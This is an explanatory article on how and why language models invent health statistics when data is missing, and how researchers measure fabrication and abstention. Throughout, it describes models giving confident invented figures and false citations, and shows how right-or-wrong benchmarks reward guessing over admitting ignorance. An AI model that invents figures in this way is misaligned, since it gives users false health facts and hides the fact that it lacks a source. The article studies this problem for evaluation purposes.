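# Invented health statistics: how often language models give figures when the data is missing, and how this is measured

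## What is an invented health statistic, and in what ways can its source data be missing?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them health questions, including some whose answer is a number, such as how common anaemia is in women or how many people die on the roads. Often the number in the reply matches a published source. An invented figure is a number that a model gives when no source exists or when it had no access to one. Invented figures appear in the same tone as sourced ones, sometimes with a decimal place.

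A model can answer from memory, using only what it learned from its training text, which always stops at some date. It can also answer with retrieval, in which software fetches documents or database values and gives them to the model before or while it answers. Hallucination is the usual word for fluent output that is false or unsupported by the model's sources, and an invented figure is one kind. The alternative is abstention, a reply that describes the figure as unknown or unavailable and gives no number.

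A health statistic is a number that describes health in a population or the performance of a test or treatment. Prevalence is the share of people who have a condition at a given time. *World health statistics 2026*, from the World Health Organization (WHO), puts the prevalence of anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood, at 30.7% of women aged 15 to 49 worldwide in 2023. Incidence counts new cases over a period, such as 131 new cases of tuberculosis per 100,000 people in 2024. Mortality counts deaths over a period, such as 14.9 road deaths per 100,000 people in 2021. Coverage is the share of people due a service who get it, such as the share of one-year-olds who have had three doses of the diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis vaccine. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags. Each statistic also depends on its base, the group it is measured against. WHO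 counts malaria cases per 1,000 people at risk and new HIV infections per 1,000 uninfected people, so either figure would be wrong if restated as per 1,000 inhabitants.

### Five faults in a number

Invention is easy to confuse with other errors. WHO's anaemia figure of 30.7% helps to separate them because WHO also publishes a 95% uncertainty interval, 26.6% to 34.9%.

1. A wrong figure differs from the published value by more than the tolerance that a study allows. "In 2023, 22% of women worldwide had anaemia" is wrong. "About 31%" would pass under most tolerances.
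2. An outdated figure was right once. WHO's estimate for 2012 was 27.6%, and a reply that offers it as the current level is more than a decade behind.
3. A real figure can end up on the wrong population or source. WHO's value for pregnant women is 35.5%, so a sentence that gives 35.5% for all women of reproductive age is false although the number is genuine.
4. False precision adds digits that the data cannot support. WHO estimates that 605 million women had anaemia in 2023, with an interval from 524 to 688 million. "605,312,000 women" is false precision.
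5. An invented figure has no source at all behind it, as when a reply puts anaemia at "41.3% of women in the northern province" of a country where nobody has tested women in that province.

Anyone with WHO's tables can catch the 22%. Nothing exists to set beside the 41.3%, so a checker has to show that a source is absent, which is a good deal harder than showing that two numbers disagree. The 41.3% might even be close to the truth, but that would be luck, and the reader of the reply could not tell. (Whether a number that the reply openly labels as an estimate belongs with the inventions depends on the counting rules.)

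### Five ways the data can be missing

An imaginary country last tested women for anaemia in a household survey in 2014, and a user asks what share of its women aged 15 to 49 had anaemia in 2024.

In the simplest case, the data is missing because nobody collected it. If a country ran no survey in 2024, for example, there is no survey result to find for that year. Such gaps are common. *Systematic review of the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery indicators* covered 217 countries and found that only a third had reported a perioperative mortality rate (deaths during or soon after surgery). Only five had documented how well patients are protected from the financial risk of an operation.

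Much more data is missing on causes of death. WHO estimates that 61 million people died in 2023. Countries reported a cause for about 21 million of those deaths, and a cause specific enough to be meaningful for only about 12 million. Of WHO's member states, 32% have never sent it any cause-of-death data, often because their death registration is weak. Between 2019 and 2023, 91% of high-income member states sent such data, compared with 8% of low-income ones. So when a user asks a chatbot how many people died of a given disease in a low-income country, it is quite likely that nobody has counted those deaths.

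In another version of the example, the health ministry did test women in 2024 but withheld the results. Governments sometimes withhold data on sensitive subjects. *Data gaps affecting health-related sustainable development goal indicators*, a study of all 194 WHO member states, lists limits on reporting and publication as one possible reason for missing data, along with the sensitivity of subjects such as violence and child abuse. The Silencing Science Tracker's *HHS Indefinitely Pauses CDC Infectious Disease Data Project* (2025) describes a recent US case. In September 2025, the US health department shelved a project at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, that would have provided real-time information on 127 notifiable diseases.

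Jeremy Jacobs of Vanderbilt University and colleagues counted paused data more systematically in an audit published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in January 2026. According to AJMC's *Unexplained Pauses Hit Nearly Half of Monthly-Updated CDC Databases, Raising Transparency Concerns* (2026), they reviewed the 1,359 databases in CDC's public catalogue on 28 October 2025 and identified the 82 that CDC had been updating at least monthly. They compared each one with its own stated schedule, allowing some extra time (HealthDay, *Long pauses in CDC surveillance databases may compromise public health decision making*, 2026). Forty-four were current, and the other 38 had stopped updating without explanation, 34 of them at least six months earlier. Thirty-three of the paused databases held vaccination data, most often on influenza (14) or COVID-19 (11). None of the current databases held vaccination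 data.

The Scientist's *Nearly Half of Once Frequently Updated CDC Databases Are Now Outdated* points out that the audit date fell during a long government shutdown, but the shutdown does not explain the 34 databases that had received no new entries since April 2025 or earlier. Jacobs and colleagues checked again on 2 December, in case the pauses were seasonal, and found that one of the 38 databases had resumed. They could not establish why any of the databases had stopped. The Independent's *Nearly half of CDC surveillance databases have stopped updating* quotes a health department spokesperson who attributed the changes to "routine data quality and system management decisions, not political direction".

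The headline of that article has the third fault listed above. The 46% applies to databases that CDC used to update at least monthly, as the article explains further down, and these make up 6% of the catalogue. Nobody knows the share for the rest, because the audit left out databases that were updated less often.

A paused database stays online with no notice that updates have ended. A language model with retrieval that fetches the last entry gets a real number from, say, March 2025 and may well present it as current, so the most likely error is an outdated figure. If the user insists on a figure for October 2025, the model has none to fetch and may invent one. The figure may still exist elsewhere, since states and medical societies have been trying to fill the gaps, as Scientific American's *A ‘shadow CDC’ is scrambling to fill gaps in public health data* reports.

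Data can also be missing because of timing. Suppose that the ministry published its 2024 results in August 2026 and that the model's training text ends before then. The figure is public, but a model answering from memory has no source for it. This is routine because health data arrive slowly. At the end of 2025, only 18% of WHO's member states had reported their deaths for 2024. WHO/Europe's *Persistent data gaps undermine key health-related goals, new study finds* (2026) covers 43 health indicators from the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030. For 2024, 41 of them lacked more than 90% of their data, compared with 11 for 2019. Much of that difference is presumably due to delay and will shrink as reports come in, but until then the latest year, which people tend to ask about, has the least data.

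Figures published after a model's training data ends can also supersede those it has learned. WHO's earlier estimates of excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic covered 2020 and 2021. The 2026 edition of its statistics extends them to 2023 and gives a total of 22.1 million. A model whose training text ends in 2025 can only repeat the older estimate or make up a newer one.

A figure may also be public but missing from the file the model is given. Suppose a user uploads a health ministry's annual report, which has tables on vaccination and maternal deaths but nothing on anaemia, and asks the model for an anaemia figure from it. The model should reply that the report has no such figure. If it instead produces the right value from memory and credits it to the report, the citation is false even though the number is correct. If it produces a number that matches no publication, the figure is invented,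 and the uploaded report makes it look better founded than it is.

Data can also be missing because the question asks about a survey, disease or province that does not exist. For example, a user might ask what a country's "2024 National Haemoglobin Census" found when no such census took place. No later publication can supply the figure. A useful reply corrects the premise. This is the only kind of missing data an outsider can be certain about, provided they made up the name and checked that nothing real shares it. With a real province, it is always possible that a small hospital study reported a figure and nobody noticed.

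A web search can find a number that is missing because of a late publication or an incomplete upload. It can at best return the 2014 result for the survey that nobody ran, and it may return nothing for the ministry's unreleased data. Whether a question counts as answerable therefore depends partly on what the model can access, and can change when someone turns on a search tool.

### Published figures with no survey behind them

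A recent figure may exist even though the country's survey is old. WHO (2025) publishes anaemia estimates for women for countries, regions and the world, and WHO can sometimes produce statistics without a recent survey, or in some cases without any survey.

In the notes to its 2026 country tables, WHO distinguishes primary data from comparable estimates. Primary data come from routine reporting or from public sources such as household surveys, and WHO prints them as reported or with minimal adjustment. WHO produces comparable estimates by adjusting or modelling country data so that figures can be compared across countries and years. It does this for countries that have underlying data and, for some indicators, for countries that have none. It warns that the uncertainty of these estimates is considerable, especially where the underlying data are limited. A blank cell in the tables can mean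 either that a figure is unavailable or that it is not applicable.

According to WHO/Europe, nearly half of the 43 indicators rest mainly on modelled estimates, 35% on data that countries report and 16% on a mixture. Modelling is meant to extend coverage, and the estimated indicators do tend to cover more countries. The quality of the estimates varies. Modelling studies of surgery often fell short on transparency, reproducibility and rigour, according to the systematic review.

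Even figures that look like plain counts can contain some modelling. The 21 million deaths with a reported cause include projections, because many countries had not yet sent their records for 2023 and WHO projected their reported deaths from trends over 2000 to 2019. The pandemic is a starker case. From 2020 to 2023, there were 7.0 million officially reported COVID-19 deaths and an estimated 22.1 million excess deaths, which also include deaths from disrupted health care. Both numbers are official, but a reply that gives 22.1 million as the reported toll misdescribes a real figure.

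Published values also change over time. WHO cautions that a change between editions of its statistics does not necessarily reflect a real trend, and that its values may differ from a country's own official ones. In May 2025 Indonesia moved from WHO's South-East Asia Region to its Western Pacific Region, and WHO recalculated some of the regional totals. An older figure for "South-East Asia" may therefore cover a different population from a newer one without either being wrong.

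A good reply to the anaemia question gives WHO's modelled estimate for the most recent year available, calls it an estimate and includes the interval, whether or not there was a survey. If a reply attributes the same number to "the 2024 national survey", it gives a false source. A number that appears in no source, including the 2014 survey and WHO's estimates, is invented. Researchers who want to test models on missing data have to look for modelled estimates before marking such a question as unanswerable, or they will penalise a model for giving a figure that WHO has published.

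## Why do language models give a number when they have none?

A language model writes its reply one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When the model answers from memory, nothing in this loop looks up a figure or checks that one exists.

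The imaginary country in the earlier example last tested its women for anaemia in 2014. If a user asks for the 2024 figure, the model might begin its reply with "In 2024, the prevalence of anaemia among women aged 15 to 49 was". In the reports and articles the model learned from, a number nearly always follows words like these, so the model assigns most of the probability for the next token to digits. The form of the number depends on the question: a percentage here, or a rate per 100,000 live births for maternal deaths. What the model has learned about the 2014 survey, neighbouring countries and other years makes some values more likely than others. It might produce "3", then "4", a decimal point and "2". Each token is plausible after the ones before it, and 34.2% looks just like a survey result.

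The part about neighbouring countries is an inference from how models learn. None of the studies in this section traced an invented health figure back to the data it came from, or tested its explanation on health statistics. They used mathematical proofs, trivia, arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, so applying their findings to health statistics is an extrapolation.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with the day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three answers were in the requested format, but they were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

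A language model is unlikely to admit that it has no figure because the documents it learned from seldom contain such admissions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No true continuation exists, but "actually never mind, I have no idea" is also unlikely because people rarely write that way. A model asked about a "2024 National Haemoglobin Census" that never took place is in much the same position.

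### Figures that appear once in the training text

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and Vempala's argument is about pretraining, and it holds even if every document is accurate.

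A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a language model towards calibration, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could predict text better by rescaling them.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of anaemia prevalence in particular districts, and 200 of them give a figure that appears nowhere else. Alan Turing found that the share of items that appear only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So about 20% of further statements from the same sources would give a figure that isn't in the training text, and a calibrated model has to put about 20% of its probability on such figures. Nothing in the training text shows which of them are true. To one decimal place, each district has one correct value and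 1,000 incorrect ones between 0 and 100%, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false figures.

The original proof covered only text that a model generates without a question. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to replies of "I don't know". With at least 99% probability over the training data,

$$\text{err} \geq s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where err is the share of replies that are false, *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* measures how far the model departs from calibration. With *s* at 0.2, 1,000 wrong answers, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the bound comes to about 0.193. With only a million examples it drops to about 0.08, because the third term is then large.

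This formula follows from a more general result about sorting. When the model's own probabilities are used to separate an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate of sorting mistakes. If the probabilities sort statements about district prevalences no better than a coin toss, the mistake rate is 50%, and almost everything the base model asserts about those prevalences will be false.

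One-off survey figures fit the description fairly well. A district's prevalence may appear only in a single annex table. WHO's worldwide figure for the same condition appears in press releases, news articles and lecture slides, so by this argument, models should make far fewer errors on it, as with the capitals of countries. Kalai and Vempala argue that one-off facts need not die out as the training text grows, because developers work to remove duplicate documents and because, in many kinds of collection, a constant share of items occurs only once however large the collection becomes.

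The proof with questions assumes that, before training, every possible answer is equally likely to be correct. That is roughly right for birthdays but not for the prevalence of anaemia, which depends on things like income, diet and malaria. This is why WHO can estimate prevalence for countries without a recent survey, and a language model may likewise come within a few percentage points of the truth. The bound predicts how often a figure will be wrong, but not by how much. If the survey found 31.4%, answers of 31.5% and 80% count equally as errors.

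Rarity is a weaker explanation for the references to publications that models are notorious for inventing, because articles and books are mentioned on many pages and few of them should appear only once in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work published in *Nature*. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, a model could also get the headline figure of a famous survey wrong, even though that figure is not rare.

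Kalai and Vempala's framework also uses a weak notion of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, the framework defines a fact as whatever the source documents can contain. It would therefore count a mistaken prevalence in those documents as a fact and a correct one that no document states as a hallucination.

Finally, the bound applies to calibrated models, and chatbots are no longer quite calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training. It is easy to build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer only the questions in a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also states that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Post-training could in principle teach them to abstain, although some kinds of post-training,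 such as fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model, can eventually make hallucinations more frequent.

### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to judge their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for any other response, including "I don't know."

Suppose a model's best figure has a 20% chance of being correct. Under grading that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns zero. A guess never scores less than an abstention under this rule, and it scores more on average if it has any chance of being right, even 1%. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, so the model should abstain.

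More generally, if a model is right with probability *p* and a wrong answer costs *L* points, guessing pays when *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* is above zero, which means when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). A tester who wants answers only above some confidence threshold *t* can turn this around and set the penalty at

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 paper incorrectly gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but the *Nature* version has the correct value.) A threshold of zero means no penalty, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

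Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer. In the tenth, WildBench, another language model scores each reply from 1 to 10, and the scoring instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" may score below a fair reply with some invented content.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model scores two percentage points higher. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, the older model would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

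In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues then tested whether ordinary scoring would discourage a developer from adopting a known remedy. With this remedy, the model answers each question twice and compares its answers, and the system abstains if they disagree. The researchers ran SimpleQA on four leading models of 2025. The questions did not include the scoring rules.

| Model | Accuracy: alone | Accuracy: with remedy | Score if errors cost 1 point: alone | Score if errors cost 1 point: with remedy |
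|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The remedy lowered all four models' accuracy but raised their scores when errors were penalized. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for every model. In a further run, the questions included the scoring rule. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have done.

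The arithmetic of this argument is hard to dispute, but the claim that it explains how chatbots behave is weaker. Kalai and colleagues show that common tests reward guessing, and they assert that developers select data, methods and models by those tests. They did not train two models under different scoring rules and compare them. The example of gpt-5-thinking-mini also counts slightly against the claim. OpenAI released it even though it abstains on half the questions and has lower accuracy than its predecessor, so a developer can evidently resist the pressure from tests.

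Kalai and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model that abstains well when the question states a penalty may still guess in ordinary use. The right penalty also depends on how much harm an error would do, and a wrong death rate does less harm in a school essay than in a vaccination plan. Sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves no category for hedged answers. For health statistics, the best available reply is often a hedged one, such as "no survey exists, but WHO's model puts it at roughly 30%", and a grader could place it in any of the three categories.

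Search doesn't remove the incentive to give a number either. If a search finds no 2024 survey, a right-or-wrong test still rewards giving a number more than reporting that the search failed. A test can include a question that has no correct number only if it accepts an abstention as the right answer, and most of the tests on the list couldn't do this.

### Evidence from inside the models

Two groups have looked inside language models for mechanisms, one to explain which digits a model produces and the other to explain whether it answers at all. Both needed access to the models' internal workings, so they used open models, which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

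Under Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many real-world collections of numbers, a number starts with the digit *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is about 30% for a 1 and under 5% for a 9. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) reports a similar skew towards small digits in a public 22.4-terabyte training collection. Shao and colleagues then wrote seven sets of arithmetic problems whose correct answers contain every digit equally often, and gave them to six open models. The models overproduced small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, for instance, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of digits, where 10% would have been right. In wrong answers, the first incorrect digit was skewed towards small values even more strongly.

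To test whether this preference causes errors, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, only while the model was writing digits. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on four kinds of problem. The digit 1 became less common in all 16 combinations of model and problem type, and between 0.18% and 5.05% of all answers changed from wrong to right. Overall accuracy changed little, by between −1.42 and +1.34 percentage points. In the combination with the most corrections, Qwen2.5-7B solving linear equations, accuracy rose by 0.68 points, so switching off the neurons must have made about 4.4% of answers wrong while correcting 5.05%. Some of the corrections may therefore be changes that any disturbance would cause when a model's answer is uncertain. Shao and colleagues regard the corrections as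 causal evidence that the neurons contribute to errors, but they do not claim that digit frequencies in the training text produced the preference.

The finding is of limited use for health statistics. A model can compute the right answer to an arithmetic problem, but not an unmeasured prevalence. Real health figures may also contain more small digits than large ones, in which case a similar skew in a model's guesses would be reasonable. At most, digit bias might affect whether an invented figure is 14.2% or 34.2%, but it cannot explain why the model gives a figure at all.

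*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines that earlier choice in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The questions came from three sets, each a mixture of answerable and unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions in one set are about things that nobody knows, such as unsolved problems and future events. In another set, they are about a passage that does not contain the answer, and in the third, they require several documents, one of which is missing.

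Before a language model writes the first token of a reply, it computes a score for every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that open an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unknown". The difference, or margin, is positive when the top-scoring answer token beats the top-scoring abstention token. The sign of the margin matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases, so the scores usually show whether the model will answer or abstain before it has written anything.

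In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the unanswerable one had the lower margin about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal states therefore contained information about which questions had no answer. Even so, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. Such a model is a stack of layers, each with attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a sublayer that processes each token separately. The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each candidate part and tuned all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They did this once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. They call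 the parts whose gates stayed open or closed despite the pressure the "circuit", which made up a median of 5.2% of a model's parts. Parts that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining were mostly in later layers and often too weak to reverse the lean toward answering that had built up by then.

Amplifying the abstention parts up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that got an answer from 29.6% to 19.7%. But it raised over-abstention, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains, by about as much, from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even at thousandfold amplification, the models still tended to answer many unanswerable questions.

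Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate small network to predict from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points better than the model's own margin, and over-abstention fell to 12.7%. The same kind of network trained on randomly chosen parts of the model was right about 69% of the time, hardly better than the margin, which is decent evidence that the circuit carries information that the rest of the model does not. On two sets of questions not used in training, the circuit-trained network's average gain shrank to 6.9 points.

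The account of early answering and late correction is less secure than these results. Removing the parts labelled as promoting answers should have produced more abstentions, but it mostly did the opposite, turning 31.7% of abstentions into answers and only 3.4% of answers into abstentions. The labels reflect how a part's effect differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, so a part labelled as promoting abstention can still push towards an answer on both. The largest models in the study, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, were used only for the trained network.

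How much of this applies to a missing health figure depends on how it is missing. The questions about passages and removed documents closely resemble the case of a user who uploads a ministry report that has nothing on anaemia. The questions about unsolved problems and future events are a poorer match for a survey that nobody ran. The wording of a question about the future often shows that it has no answer yet, but "What share of women had anaemia in 2024?" reads the same whether or not anyone tested them.

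## How are wrong answers, invented answers and abstentions counted?

To measure how often a model invents health figures, a researcher has to ask it for figures that do not exist and, which is harder, confirm that they do not exist. The test also needs questions that have answers, because otherwise a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would get full marks.

### Proving that a figure is absent

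Blank cells in official tables can be used to write unanswerable questions, but a blank shows only that the table's compiler printed no value there. A statistical office may leave out a figure that covers only a handful of people to protect their privacy, and the health ministry, a university or a hospital may have published that figure elsewhere.

A question can be answerable even if nobody has published the figure it asks for. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) deliberately built the test in *OpenEstimate* from such figures. They took public datasets, including the US health survey NHANES, chose up to three conditions at random and calculated an average for the people who met them, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes whose blood mercury is within a certain range. That number probably doesn't appear in any text a model has learned from, but anyone with the survey's records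 can calculate it, including a model that can download data and run code. A researcher who had marked the question as unanswerable would count that model's correct answer as an invention.

Researchers can be more certain that an answer is missing if they delete it from the document themselves. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took this approach with three existing sets of mathematics and science questions. They copied each question that came with some background and deleted everything before the final sentence from the copy, so that the original could be answered and the copy could not. For health statistics, a researcher could remove the anaemia row from a ministry's report and then ask a model for the anaemia figure.

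The researcher also has to delete any figures from which a model could recalculate the missing one. For example, a model can work out the missing total if the report still has rows for pregnant women and for other women, with the number of women in each group. The original report may have been in the model's training data, so the question should ask for the figure "according to this report", and the researcher should decide beforehand how to count a correct value that comes from training data.

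Asking about an invented survey, such as the "2024 National Haemoglobin Census", removes any doubt about whether the figure exists. But the question then tests whether a model detects a false premise, and a model might reject an odd name while still inventing results for real surveys in years when they did not run. Kirichenko and colleagues separate questions with false premises from questions whose answers are unknown. Invented names also stop being useful once they are public, because models can learn them. For a similar reason, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) released only 10% of the 6,000 factual questions in *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the company Artificial Analysis.

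In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used multiple-choice questions. Their test, Abstain-QA, has 2,900 questions, each with five options, one of which is "I don't know/None of the above". In half the questions, they replaced the correct option with a plausible wrong one. The answers are easy to score, but removing the correct option is a poor imitation of a missing health figure. Suppose the options for the worldwide prevalence of anaemia in women are 22%, 26%, 35% and 41%. A model that has learned WHO's figure of 30.7% will choose "none of the above" because the four figures are wrong, and the test will record an abstention. Madhusudhan and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice may not capture how people use these models.

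A search for data on a real country can always miss a small study, so the best a researcher can do is have two people search independently, record the sources and dates, and repeat the search when testing the models. Missed studies make models look worse than they are. If a model gives figures for 40 of 100 supposedly unanswerable questions, and 10 of those figures turn out to be correct and published, it invented 30 figures on 90 questions, or 33% rather than 40%.

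### Matching the questions and fixing the tolerance

Each unanswerable question needs a similar question that can be answered. The imaginary country from earlier tested its women for anaemia in 2014 but not in 2024, so asking the same question about each year makes a pair. If the recent year were unanswerable in every pair, a model that always abstained on that year would score perfectly without any information about which surveys took place. Some pairs should therefore come from countries that ran a survey in 2024 but not in 2014.

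The answerable and unanswerable questions should also cover subjects that are about equally well known. If the answerable questions are about world totals and the unanswerable ones are about districts, the test partly measures how a model responds to questions about obscure places. Unanswerable questions made by deleting information from answerable ones can also be too easy to spot, because without the background they may refer to people or quantities that have not been introduced.

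For the answerable questions, the researcher has to decide in advance how close a number must be to count as correct. With a tolerance of one percentage point around 30.7%, a reply of 31% counts as correct and a reply of 27.6%, WHO's estimate for 2012, counts as wrong. Accepting any answer within WHO's 95% interval, 26.6% to 34.9%, would count the outdated 2012 figure as correct. A fixed tolerance of one point is too loose for rare conditions, because for a prevalence of 0.3% it accepts anything up to 1.3%, more than four times the true value. A tolerance relative to the published value, say 5% of it, avoids this.

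Wide tolerances also count more lucky guesses as correct. If a model picks a number at random between 20% and 50%, a tolerance of five points either side of 30.7% will accept a third of its picks.

The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience are inconsistent about numbers. The rule is that a number must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. In one example, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million. In another, "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28 million, because it has more detail than the question needs. In a third, a height of 1.75 metres is correct when the reference is 1.73, which breaks the rule. A model judge following these instructions could reasonably grade the same near miss as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

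The same goes for any other cut-off. In one version of Abstain-QA, models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and Madhusudhan and colleagues counted every answer rated 3 or lower as an abstention. They chose 3 because all the models performed best at that cut-off, so the scores somewhat overstate how well the method works.

### Five kinds of reply

Madhusudhan and colleagues sort the replies into a table they call the answerable-unanswerable confusion matrix. It adapts the standard table for judging a medical test, with an answer taking the place of a positive result.

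| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | True positive | Impossible |
| Any other answer | False positive | False positive |
| Abstention | False negative | True negative |

The matrix uses the same name for wrong and invented answers. For health statistics, counting them separately is better because invented figures are harder for readers to catch. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, has a version of the matrix with five separate counts. This separation is still imperfect, because a wrong reply to an answerable question may come from faulty recall or a pure guess.

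Results from Abstain-QA show that one model can score higher than another on answerable questions yet abstain far less often on unanswerable ones, so both measures are needed. On 1,000 questions about facts such as people's occupations and the producers of films, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the right option for 96.0% of the answerable questions, and the newer GPT-4 Turbo did so for 91.2%. On the unanswerable questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained 16.2% of the time, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4 Turbo.

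### A worked example

Suppose two imaginary models, A and B, each get 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions about health statistics.

| Reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct figure (*C*) | 60 | 80 |
| Answerable, wrong figure (*W*) | 25 | 18 |
| Answerable, abstention (*O*) | 15 | 2 |
| Unanswerable, invented figure (*F*) | 40 | 85 |
| Unanswerable, abstention (*T*) | 60 | 15 |

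B gives more correct figures, and A abstains more often when it lacks one. The usual measures are all ratios of these five counts.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate | *F* / (*F* + *T*) | 40% | 85% |
| Over-abstention rate | *O* / (*C* + *W* + *O*) | 15% | 2% |
| Answer rate | (*C* + *W* + *F*) / all questions | 62.5% | 91.5% |
| Recall of abstention | *T* / (*F* + *T*) | 60% | 15% |
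| Precision of abstention | *T* / (*O* + *T*) | 80% | 88% |
| Share of given figures that are wrong or invented | (*W* + *F*) / (*C* + *W* + *F*) | 52% | 56% |
| Hallucination rate among non-correct replies (answerable questions only) | *W* / (*W* + *O*) | 62.5% | 90% |
| AA-Omniscience Index (answerable questions only) | 100 × (*C* − *W*) / (*C* + *W* + *O*) | 35 | 62 |
| The same index over all 200 questions | 100 × (*C* − *W* − *F*) / all questions | −2.5 | −11.5 |

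B's fabrication rate is more than twice A's, but the share of given figures that are wrong or invented is nearly the same for both models. The results differ because B also gives 80 correct figures, which enlarge the denominator of the second measure. The fabrication rate is the more useful measure for a user who asks about an unmeasured district, since correct figures for other places will not help. Someone who receives a spreadsheet that a model has filled in needs the second measure to estimate how many of its cells are unreliable.

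However, that share depends on the mix of questions. If only 10% of the questions were unanswerable and the models behaved as before, 33% of A's figures and 26% of B's would be wrong or invented, so B would look better. The two models' shares are equal when about a third of the questions are unanswerable. Nobody knows the right proportion for real health questions, and most such tests use an even split for convenience. The fabrication and over-abstention rates don't depend on the mix because each uses only one type of question. Reporting both rates, with the counts, lets readers work out the result for their own mix.

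Precision of abstention is the share of a model's abstentions that were justified, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. B invents 85 figures but has the higher precision, because it abstains so rarely that it has little chance to abstain wrongly. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was generally high among the models they tested, so they concentrated on recall. If every reply is either a figure or an abstention, recall and the fabrication rate add up to 100%.

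The names of these measures are not standard. Madhusudhan and colleagues use "abstention rate" for the share of all questions on which a model abstains, which is 37.5% for A. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same term for the share of only those questions that require abstention, which would make A's rate 60%. *Know Your Limits* includes wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator of recall, on the view that a model should also abstain when it would otherwise be wrong. This lowers A's recall from 60% to 48% and B's from 15% to 13%. "Precision" is ambiguous too. Madhusudhan and colleagues use it for the share of given answers that are correct, which is 48% for A.

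### One number for everything

The AA-Omniscience Index is a single score, from −100 to 100, equal to the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Abstentions and partially correct answers add nothing to the score but still count toward the total number of questions.

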